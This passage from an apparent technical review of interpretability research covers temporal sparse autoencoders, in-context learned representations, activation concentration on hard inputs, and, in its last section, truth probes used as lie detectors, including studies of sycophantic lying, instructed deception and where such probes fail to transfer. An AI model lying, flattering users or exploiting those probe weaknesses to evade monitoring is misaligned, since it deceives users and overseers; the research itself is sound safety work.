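The other gap is between m and the dimension that rises with position. The measured dimension is calculated across activations from different texts, whereas m describes the surface around a single activation. A hundred isolated points in perpendicular directions would have a measured dimension of 100, but m would be zero. The rising dimension therefore doesn't show that real SAEs have too small a budget late in a text. Even so, support switching, like feature absorption, is a reason not to treat a change in active latents as a change in the network's encoding.

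### Temporal Feature Analysis

To take account of context, Lubana and colleagues designed *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which the conference version calls the Temporal SAE. It splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

hₜ ≈ D pₜ + D nₜ

An attention layer computes the predictable latents pₜ as a weighted average over earlier positions, with weights that depend on the current activation hₜ. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel latents nₜ from the remainder, hₜ − D pₜ. Only the novel latents must be sparse, and only they are assumed to be independent across positions, so the predictable latents can persist through a passage.

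On Gemma-2-2B, the new method and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance on web text and 75% on code. On stories, the new method explained 73% and the SAE 72%. The two weren't compared at equal sparsity, because the new method allows any number of predictable latents to be active. About 2,000 dictionary directions contribute mainly to the predictable part, but their combined activity varies in only about 20 to 30 dimensions.

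The researchers used a Fourier transform to separate the activations for a story into slowly and quickly changing parts. They then measured how well the latents' pattern of similarities between tokens matched each part, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part of the activations | Ordinary SAEs | Predictable latents | Novel latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.35–0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Fast | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

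The numbers support the claim that ordinary SAEs resemble the fast part more than the slow part but keep some of the slow part. This is weaker than Lubana and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary SAEs resemble only the fast part. In 50 stories with abrupt changes of scene, the predictable latents were also much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary latents mostly weren't. Grouping tokens by their ordinary latents tended to put together repetitions of the same word, such as "and", from different parts of the story.

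**Dialogue.** The researchers then applied the tools, all trained on the base model, to 1,000 conversations with the chat version of Gemma. On a two-dimensional map, only the predictable latents clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged tokens by position. These latents also traced a smooth path through a conversation, scoring 2.0 on a measure of how winding the path is, compared with 27 to 32 for ordinary SAEs.

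The raw activations scored 25, though, so the SAEs were about as winding as the activations they describe. Some of the smoothness of the predictable latents comes from averaging. If each position averaged the previous 100 tokens, neighboring positions would share 99 of them and have similar values regardless of the text. Averaging alone would blur the boundaries between events, so it probably doesn't fully explain the results on stories. A moving average of ordinary SAE latents would be a more demanding comparison.

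Garden-path sentences lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun but is the verb. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with easier versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They reasoned that a model must keep both readings open until it reaches the object, so the similarity between the verb's latents and the subject's should be about the same in both versions. The two similarities were 0.47 and 0.44 for the predictable latents, and 0.05 and 0.44 for a BatchTopK SAE.

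This result is harder to interpret than the story results. The models read from left to right, so the activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat", which comes later. If the model expects a noun at that point, a latent that reflects the noun reading is correct. "Old" and "sailors" are also different kinds of word, so one would expect different similarities from a tool that responds to individual words.

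The method has practical limits too. Both parts are trained together to reconstruct the activation, and in Llama the novel part sometimes took over and the predictable part went unused. Switching from TopK to BatchTopK fixed this. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part made up only about 40% of the overall size of the latents, compared with 74% to 80% of the overall size of the reconstruction in the middle of Gemma. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit late layers better, because the model discards context there if it isn't needed for the next token.

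### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell what a model has learned from the context and what it already knew. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), used prompts whose structure the model could not have seen in training. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. Then they took a random walk, moving to a neighboring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list. The prompt never mentioned the grid, but the model had to continue the list with a word that neighbored the last one on it.

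For each word, the researchers averaged its activations over the latest 50 tokens. They plotted these averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid, or like a ring when the researchers arranged the words on a ring instead. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

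To measure this without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the activations of connected words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all pairs of words i and j that are neighbors

The energy fell as the context grew. The model's accuracy, measured as the total probability it gave to valid next words, rose slowly at first, then began to rise much faster shortly after the energy reached its minimum. The context length at which this faster rise began increased with grid size, following a power law.

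The researchers tested whether simple memorization could explain the accuracy. If a model knew a word's neighbors after seeing the word once, its accuracy after l tokens would be the chance that the word had already appeared. With n words, that is approximately

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For a ring of 50 words, this gives 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The model's slow start and later acceleration fit neither this curve nor a similar one that required two appearances. Park and colleagues propose that the model instead lowers the energy through something like optimization.

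Another experiment used the days of the week, which already have a circular arrangement in the model. The researchers put them on a ring in a scrambled order. The original circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model also learned to follow the new order. It had kept its encoding of the usual order and added the new one along other directions. The ordinary meanings of "apple" and "orange" could likewise remain along directions that a plot of two components doesn't show.

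Lubana and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with a grid of nine words. The predictable latents reproduced the grid clearly, while ordinary SAE latents reproduced it only partially. The researchers then replaced the last word's position on the plot with that of another word. With the predictable latents, this shifted the model's predictions to the new word's neighbors for four of the nine words and failed for the other five. It essentially never worked with ordinary SAEs. This test is better evidence than a smooth path on a map because it shows an effect on the model's output.

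### Does the model use the new arrangement?

A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, gives a simpler explanation of how the model finds valid words. An *induction circuit* is a set of attention heads that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts the token that came next. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors on the grid, so this rule gives valid answers without any map of the grid. Removing the attention heads in these circuits substantially reduced the model's performance. Park and colleagues' memorization curves don't rule out this explanation, because the curves are based on perfect recall after one or two appearances, and copying could become reliable more gradually.

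The grid-like geometry could then be a by-product. To find what followed a token earlier, an induction circuit first copies information about each token into the position after it. Suppose that in a random walk around a ring of six words, every word starts with its own perpendicular vector of length 1, and each position adds the previous word's vector to its own. Averaged over many visits, the activation for word A, with neighbors B and F, is

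A + ½B + ½F

The averages then have a cosine similarity of 0.67 for neighboring words, 0.17 for words two steps apart, and 0 for words opposite each other. One step of copying has produced a ring without any search for the overall structure. However, in a preliminary test, Park and colleagues found that changing activations along the plotted components affected the model's ability to predict valid words. The geometry may therefore have some influence, but it needn't be the main way the model solves the task.

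Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use the arrangement for anything else. They reproduced the geometry in the open models Gemma 3 (in three sizes) and OLMo 2, and varied where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued with valid words when the walk was the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The geometry was about equally clear in both cases. This difference in performance is what one would expect from an induction circuit, because the current token in the second case is a formatting token rather than the last word of the walk.

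In a harder test, the prompt contained the walk and then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models reached about 40% accuracy at best. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty in learning the rule can't fully explain the failures. Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had some success on the original task but were still unreliable.

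The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. The copying explanation predicts this for the two-step rule, because the word before each answer is no longer its neighbor on the grid. A probe for grid position fitted on the walk would probably lose accuracy on the examples, only a few lines later in the same prompt.

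## Harder and less familiar inputs: how concentrated the activations become

Activations change with the difficulty of an input as well as with its length. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that a few coordinates make up more of a language model's final-layer activation on harder tasks. Their explanation is that the model spreads its activation over many coordinates on inputs it has learned well and over fewer on unfamiliar ones. If they are right, a tool fitted on familiar inputs will have been fitted to less concentrated activations than the model produces where it is least reliable.

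### Top-k Energy

Their main measure, *Top-k Energy*, is the share of an activation's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates:

Top-k Energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

The vectors (9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) each have ten coordinates and a sum of squares of 90. The top 10% is a single coordinate, so Top-10% Energy is 81/90 = 90% for the concentrated vector and 9/90 = 10% for the spread-out one. Doubling every coordinate changes neither percentage.

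Jin and colleagues call an activation with high Top-k Energy "sparse", even if none of its coordinates is zero, as in the concentrated vector above. For an SAE, sparsity instead refers to how many latents are active.

### Four kinds of difficulty

The researchers measured the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. They asked the models to answer without written reasoning, because the pattern was less stable with it. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and about 70 billion weights.

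The mathematics experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations between difficulty level and three measures of concentration, including Top-10% Energy, all had absolute values above 0.89. The model was also less accurate at the levels where its activations were more concentrated. A sample of 10,000 problems from a larger collection, DeepMath-103K, showed the same trend.

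For the second test, the researchers added wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, leaving the question text unchanged. Each question already had ten options, and they made five or ten more by altering existing ones, for example by flipping a sign. In Qwen2.5-3B, activations became more concentrated with each addition in nearly every subject.

They then put a passage before a question that either agreed with what the model had learned in training or contradicted it. One contradictory passage said that an equation shows the equality of "9" expressions instead of two. Contradictory passages raised Top-10% Energy in Qwen2.5-3B by about 5 percentage points, and three much larger models showed the same pattern. They also varied the text before simple questions, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?", in a comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

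| Text before the question | Example | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 67.2% |
| Unrelated fact | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 67.7% |
| False statement | "On the inside, bananas are green." | 69.4% |
| Random word | "Promotion" | 82.0% |

A false statement raised the figure by about 2 points compared with a related fact, and a random word raised it by about 15.

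The last test kept the question fixed and varied the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer backgrounds gave more concentrated activations, but only in the final layers. Length can't explain all four results, since the random-word prompt was shorter than the full-sentence prompts. But it may explain part of the multiple-choice result, because extra options lengthen the prompt.

### Concentration during training

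Nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly which inputs are familiar to them. Jin and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on an artificial *knowledge graph*, a network of facts of the form "entity 1 has relation 5 to entity 2". Rules generated further facts. For example, if x has relation 1 to y, and y has relation 2 to z, then x has relation 3 to z. The models learned to complete such facts, and the researchers tested them on three groups:

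- facts from the training data
- unseen facts that follow from rules with three or more steps
- unseen facts that follow from rules with one or two steps

The short rules were harder because they often allowed several correct answers to the same question. After 2,500 training steps, the largest model, with 32 layers and 1.3 billion weights, scored 81%, 63% and 38% on the three groups. Its Top-10% Energy followed the same order of difficulty:

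| Training steps | Training facts | Long rules | Short rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 46.4% | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| 2,000 | 46.1% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| 2,500 | 45.7% | 45.9% | 46.2% |

Smaller models showed no consistent order.

Jin and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of training facts over 5,000 steps. Top-5% Energy rose from 27.5% to about 32% over roughly the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. Top-5% Energy then fell to 27.8% as accuracy settled at around 75%. They interpret the rise as the model selecting a few useful features, and the fall as the model spreading what it has learned over many coordinates. On their account, activations for unfamiliar inputs stay concentrated because these inputs miss most of the second phase.

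The table only partly supports that account. The groups are in the predicted order, but they differ by about half a percentage point, a tenth of the effect that contradictory passages had in Qwen. Under that account, the gap should also widen as the model spreads out its activations for the facts it has mastered. But between steps 1,500 and 2,500, Top-10% Energy fell by about 0.8 points in all three groups, and the gap between training facts and short rules shrank slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55 points.

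### What the theorem proves

Jin and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified model. Two things change the activations during training: the gradient of the prediction loss, and *weight decay*, a common penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. Let N be the average absolute value of a coordinate over all training examples. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, N changes at the rate

dN/dt = G − λN + R

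where G is the effect of the loss gradient, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and R stands for influences that the simplified model leaves out. If G + R never exceeds some bound B early in training, N must fall whenever it is above B/λ. This is the concentration phase.

For the later phase, the theorem assumes that some examples stay hard, that their gradients enlarge coordinates that are already active, that different examples interfere little with one another, and that N starts low enough. Under these conditions, G outweighs the other terms and N rises. The theorem doesn't show that training ever meets these conditions.

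The theorem also matches the experiments poorly. N depends on scale, so halving every coordinate halves N but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged, and weight decay causes this kind of shrinkage. The researchers trained their transformers on the knowledge graph without weight decay (λ = 0), and in that case the theorem no longer predicts the early fall. In the later phase, the growth comes from examples the model still gets wrong, whereas under the familiarity account it should come from examples the model has mastered. And since the theorem covers only training examples, it can't explain why unseen inputs would remain concentrated. The case for the familiarity account therefore rests on the experiments.

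### Single problems and middle layers

The correlations on MATH-500 appear to compare the five difficulty levels with the average concentration at each level, which leaves out the variation between problems at the same level. With only five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Across individual DeepMath problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation, respectively. If both quantities roughly follow a bell curve, the harder of two randomly chosen problems has the more concentrated activation 54% of the time in the larger model and 59% in the smaller one. Concentration is therefore too unreliable to use as a warning that a particular input is hard or unfamiliar.

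The researchers did find a use for single scores in choosing worked examples for Qwen2.5-7B. For each problem, they chose examples with a similar meaning and a similar Top-k Energy. The model solved 76.6% of MATH-500 with these examples, compared with 75.2% with examples chosen by an existing method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, and some of it may come from the match in meaning.

The effect also depends on the layer. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the correlation was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly less concentrated activations. Many probes and SAEs use activations from middle layers, such as layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the last-layer result may not apply to them.

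### Rotated coordinates and outliers

Top-k Energy depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which reduces the largest coordinate's share of the energy from 100% to 50%. But rotating a model's activations and weights together leaves its output unchanged, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to compress language models. *ConQuR* (2026) notes that RMSNorm, a common normalization step, doesn't prevent this because it depends only on a vector's length.

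A random rotation turns almost any long vector into one whose coordinates look like draws from a bell curve, with a Top-10% Energy of about 44%, whatever it was before. Rotating the activations could therefore erase nearly all the difference in concentration between easy and hard inputs without changing any of the model's answers. For Top-5% Energy, the figure is about 28%, which is where the transformer trained on the knowledge graph started and ended, so its "spread-out" activations are about as concentrated as random draws from a bell curve.

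In trained language models, however, some coordinates stand out. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* that a few last-layer coordinates take extreme values on most inputs. In most models, these coordinates push the prediction towards common words. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights had 38 of them. Setting them to zero cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, while doing the same to 38 random coordinates made almost no difference.

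This suggests another explanation for the results of Jin and colleagues. If a hard input produces little evidence for any particular answer, the other coordinates may be smaller, which would raise the outliers' share of the energy even if their values stayed the same. High concentration would then mean that the model is defaulting to common words, rather than using a narrower set of features. Recalculating Top-k Energy without the outlier coordinates would help distinguish the two explanations.

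### Is it difficulty or unfamiliarity?

Jin and colleagues treat difficulty as a form of distance from the training data, but the two don't always occur together. A random word in front of an easy question makes the prompt strange without making the question much harder, and it had the largest effect in their comparison of contexts. This favors unfamiliarity as the explanation. In the knowledge graph, however, the hardest facts came from the shortest rules, and they were hard because several answers were correct.

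Hard mathematics problems may even be familiar to a model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is related to the model used on MATH-500, could complete more than half of that benchmark's questions exactly when given the first 60% of the text. Many of them were probably in its training data. A level 5 problem is still hard to solve even if the model has memorized its wording.

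Difficulty is also more than one property. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The probes predicted human ratings well, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on one set of competition problems, but were much worse at predicting difficulty measured by language models' performance.

Uncertainty about the next token might connect several of the results, since extra options, contradictory passages and rules with several answers could all increase it. But uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that a model computes less. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, estimated how much of a model's computation is needed to reproduce its predictions. Across ten models, more uncertain predictions tended to need more of it, with an average correlation of 0.22.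 Jin and colleagues suggest that false statements activate fewer of the circuits that retrieve knowledge, but concentrated activations in the last layer are weak evidence for that.

### Why concentration is not a change of format

The concentration of activations can change even when the network encodes every feature the same way. Suppose a network represents four features, each with its own coordinate. A familiar input contains all four and produces the activation (2, 2, 2, 2), while an unfamiliar input contains only the first and produces (2, 0, 0, 0). The largest coordinate's share of the energy rises from 25% to 100%, but the fixed-code assumption still holds, and a probe that reads the first coordinate gets 2 for both inputs.

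Now suppose that the network moves the first feature to the second coordinate, so that (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0, 0). The format has changed and the probe reads zero, but the concentration is still 100%. A change of format therefore need not affect Top-k Energy, which can also rise when the format stays the same. The concentration of the code for a single content is part of its encoding format, but Top-k Energy describes the whole activation, with all its contents together.

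One could test this directly by fitting a probe for, say, the branch of mathematics on level 1 problems, testing it on level 5 problems, and then refitting it on those. Jin and colleagues report no such transfer test. Some of the change they measured may also be new content, since Lugoloobi and Russell's probes suggest that models represent difficulty itself.

### Concentrated activations and rising dimension

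The result on long backgrounds seems to conflict with the finding of Lubana and colleagues that the dimension of activations grows along a text. The two measures describe different things, however. Top-k Energy describes how one activation distributes its energy over coordinates. The dimension describes how many directions the activations of many texts occupy at the same position, and it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. With ten coordinates, the two can give opposite answers:

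| Activations of the texts | Top-10% Energy of each | Dimension across texts |
|---|---|---|
| Each lies along one of the ten axes, all equally often | 100% | 10 |
| All are (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 10% | 1 |

As a text gets longer, its activation could become more concentrated while differing more from the activations of other texts. The measurements also differ, since Lubana and colleagues worked mainly with middle layers and hundreds of tokens, while Jin and colleagues found their effect in the final layers with thousands of tokens. Jin and colleagues saw little change in the middle layers.

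In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in mathematics. They had Qwen2.5 models write solutions to 86 MATH-500 problems, half easy (level 1) and half hard (level 5). For each solution, they counted how many directions were needed to capture 95% of the variance in its activations, three-quarters of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average was 155 for easy problems and 285 for hard ones. Solution length may explain part of this difference, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and a longer series of activations can vary in more directions. The count describes how activations differ over a whole solution, while Top-k Energy describes the shape of one activation before the answer begins, so this result doesn't contradict the higher Top-k Energy on hard problems.

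### SAEs with a fixed number of active latents

Jin and colleagues didn't test SAEs, so any consequences for them are an inference. A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents on every input. Suppose this number is 50, and a familiar input contains 80 features while a hard one contains 30. The SAE has to leave out or merge features of the familiar input, but it has 20 spare latents on the hard one, which it may use to reduce small reconstruction errors. A researcher comparing the two inputs could mistake these spare latents for features of hard problems. A BatchTopK SAE could avoid this by using more latents on the familiar input and fewer on the hard one.

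This assumes that a concentrated activation contains fewer features, which may not be true, because latents rarely line up with single coordinates. If outlier coordinates cause the concentration, a few latents might be enough to reproduce them. The SAE would then score well on reconstruction for hard inputs even if it missed most of the remaining content. One could test this by training a BatchTopK SAE on the last layer and comparing the number of active latents and the error outside the outlier coordinates across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500.

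## Truth probes tested on other kinds of truth and deception

A probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true could serve as a lie detector if it works on lies unlike those in its training data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes trained on one set of simple statements, such as comparisons of numbers, could work on another, such as Spanish translations. They also found that shifting activations along a probe's direction could make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true. Probes trained only on affirmative statements tended to fail on statements with "not". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this failure with two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one whose sign flips when a statement is negated.

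The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, is in the transition, where the two directions explain about equal shares of the variance related to truth.

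Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that no general direction exists. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between some trivia datasets, but mostly not between trivia, biology and mathematics.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

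Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right, because a model can have general and specific truth directions at once. Their main experiments used layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, and five kinds of statement:

- **definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **logical:** "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
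- **fictional:** "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- **ethical:** a description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

They added two kinds of lie. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a biography that presented the user as an expert and stated the user's answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, and as honest if the user's answer matched the original. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish lies from honest replies.

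For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Under this prompt, the user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as a lie and a false one as honest.

Probes trained and tested on the same domain scored above 0.95. A probe trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four (for instance, 0.99 when trained on definitional truth and tested on empirical truth), and on some existing tests in which models lie to reach a goal. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

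The labels in the expectation-inverted data are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that learned literal truth from them would score 0 on ordinary statements. The score of 0.28, which would be 0.72 if the probe's answers were reversed, suggests that the probe learned partly literal truth and partly something else.

The good transfer among the five kinds of truth also calls for some caution, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements and made the false ones by negating true ones, often by adding "not". A probe that had learned to respond to "not" would therefore transfer too. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history, but gives a similar warning that all of them used the same template. The ethical statements came from a different source, though, and can be true with or without "not", so this cue probably doesn't explain all the transfer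 that Ying and colleagues found.

### How general and specific directions can coexist

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let y be +1 for an honest statement and −1 for a lie, and let g, p₁ and p₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1. The activations are

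domain 1: y(g + 3p₁)

domain 2: y(g + 3p₂)

plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The direction g carries honesty in both domains, but p₁ and p₂ are stronger. A probe trained on domain 1 learns g + 3p₁, because that separates its training data best. In domain 2 most of this direction picks up only noise. The table gives the AUROC with g and with g removed.

| Probe | With g | Without g |
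|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on domain 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on domain 1, tested on domain 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Trained on both, tested on either | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The direction g alone, on either | 0.92 | – |

When g is present, transfer is poor even though a general direction exists, as Ying and colleagues argue. But the probe trained on both domains does equally well without g, because it can add p₁ and p₂, just as the pooled probe did for French and English.

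A better test for a general direction is to train a probe on every domain but one and test it on the one left out. Ying and colleagues tested their all-domain probe only on domains it had been trained on. Azizian and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, and performance dropped substantially each time. They also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, which matches the prediction in the column without g.

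Transfer between the five kinds of truth is stronger evidence for a shared direction than the pooled probe's results. A probe trained on definitions reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, so the two must have something in common that the probe detects, whether truth or a cue. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why it might be truth. When true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model can predict the next words better by tracking whether the text so far is true. Their one-layer model learned a truth direction from artificial data of this kind.

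Ying and colleagues also looked for domain-specific directions by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, training another, and so on. The first five directions all had high accuracy across domains. This would be impossible if each domain had only one direction and these directions were perpendicular and equally strong. Removing the direction of their sum would leave vectors that add up to zero, and no direction can have a positive dot product with all of them. The activations must therefore encode honesty redundantly, though each of the five directions could still be a sum of domain-specific ones.

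After removing these directions, and others that only some domains shared, the researchers trained probes on single domains again. Each new probe was still accurate on its own domain but near chance elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers erased what a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth and retrained probes on the rest. A retrained probe transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

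To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them one at a time to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it assessed answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and 0.93, so both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. However, the questions were all factual, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more.

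### When the cosine is misleading

Much of the argument for separate directions rests on low cosine similarity between probes. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and that the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines below 0.15 between the directions for correct answers to three sets of questions, in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

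Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, even those along which activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank every example identically if only the first coordinate varies in the data, yet their cosine is −0.8, which makes them look almost opposed. The researchers estimate that most of the variance in Llama 3.3 70B lies in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so the cosine between two probes could be a poor guide to how similarly they rank examples.

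Their alternative weights the comparison by C, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

weighted cosine = (a₁ · C a₂) / √[(a₁ · C a₁)(a₂ · C a₂)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two probes. Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Definitional and empirical probes transferred almost perfectly even though their ordinary cosine was near zero.

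The 98% is high, but it partly follows from how the measure is defined. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A domain's own probe is almost perfect on that data, so any other probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well. The measure corrects a misleading statistic but doesn't explain why some domains share a direction. It also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so it can't predict performance on a kind of lie that nobody has labeled yet.

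The objection weakens the geometric evidence of Azizian and colleagues, but not their finding that probes failed to transfer. It applies less to Armstrong and colleagues, who used the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, because dimensions that hardly vary contribute little to that difference. The cosines between their directions were also consistent with how the directions transferred. A direction fitted on science questions helped on related school subjects but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

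### What chat training changes

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four kinds of truth (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The probe directions for truth and sycophancy were also more similar in the base models.

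A sycophancy probe trained on the 70-billion-parameter chat model still detected sycophancy almost perfectly, so the model still contained the relevant information. Chat training had changed how that information was arranged relative to ordinary truth. The researchers suggest this may be why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison doesn't show which change caused the other, or whether something else caused both. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily.

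Instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect within a single model. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth probes trained on simple facts were almost perpendicular to those trained without the instruction. This comparison uses ordinary cosine similarity, which has the weakness just described, but the original probes also lost accuracy sharply in some layers. With the instruction, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. A probe trained on two-step sums, which had transferred only weakly without the instruction, reached an average AUROC of 0.96.

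### Probes matched to a type of deception

If no single probe catches every lie, one could train a separate probe for each type. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They used *instruction pairs*, each of which presents the same factual statement as the model's own reply, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive. A probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the reply. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe would respond to the intention rather than to whether the completed statement was true.

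In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. The researchers then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest/dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
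| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The universal probe gained 0.032, which is a fair estimate because the researchers selected it on examples that they then excluded from the test. The gain of 0.108 from matched probes is an upper limit, because they tried all the probes on each dataset and reported the best score on that same data, so some of the winners will have been lucky. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so chance would typically move the score of a probe with a true AUROC of 0.70 up or down by about 0.07. If the errors were independent, the best of 16 such probes would appear to reach about 0.83. The actual inflation is smaller because all the probes score the same replies, so their errors overlap. Achieving the 0.108 gain would also require knowing which probe suits the deception at hand.

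Two further tests show that luck doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They reported ranks rather than AUROC for this test, so it doesn't give a corrected value for the 0.108. In the second test, they generated new replies for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 types but was among the top three on only 8. Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that part of what they detect is common to several types.

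More varied training prompts don't seem to be enough. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a single probe on such prompts and tested it on 31 models. Its median accuracy, averaged over honest and deceptive replies, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on the standard prompts.

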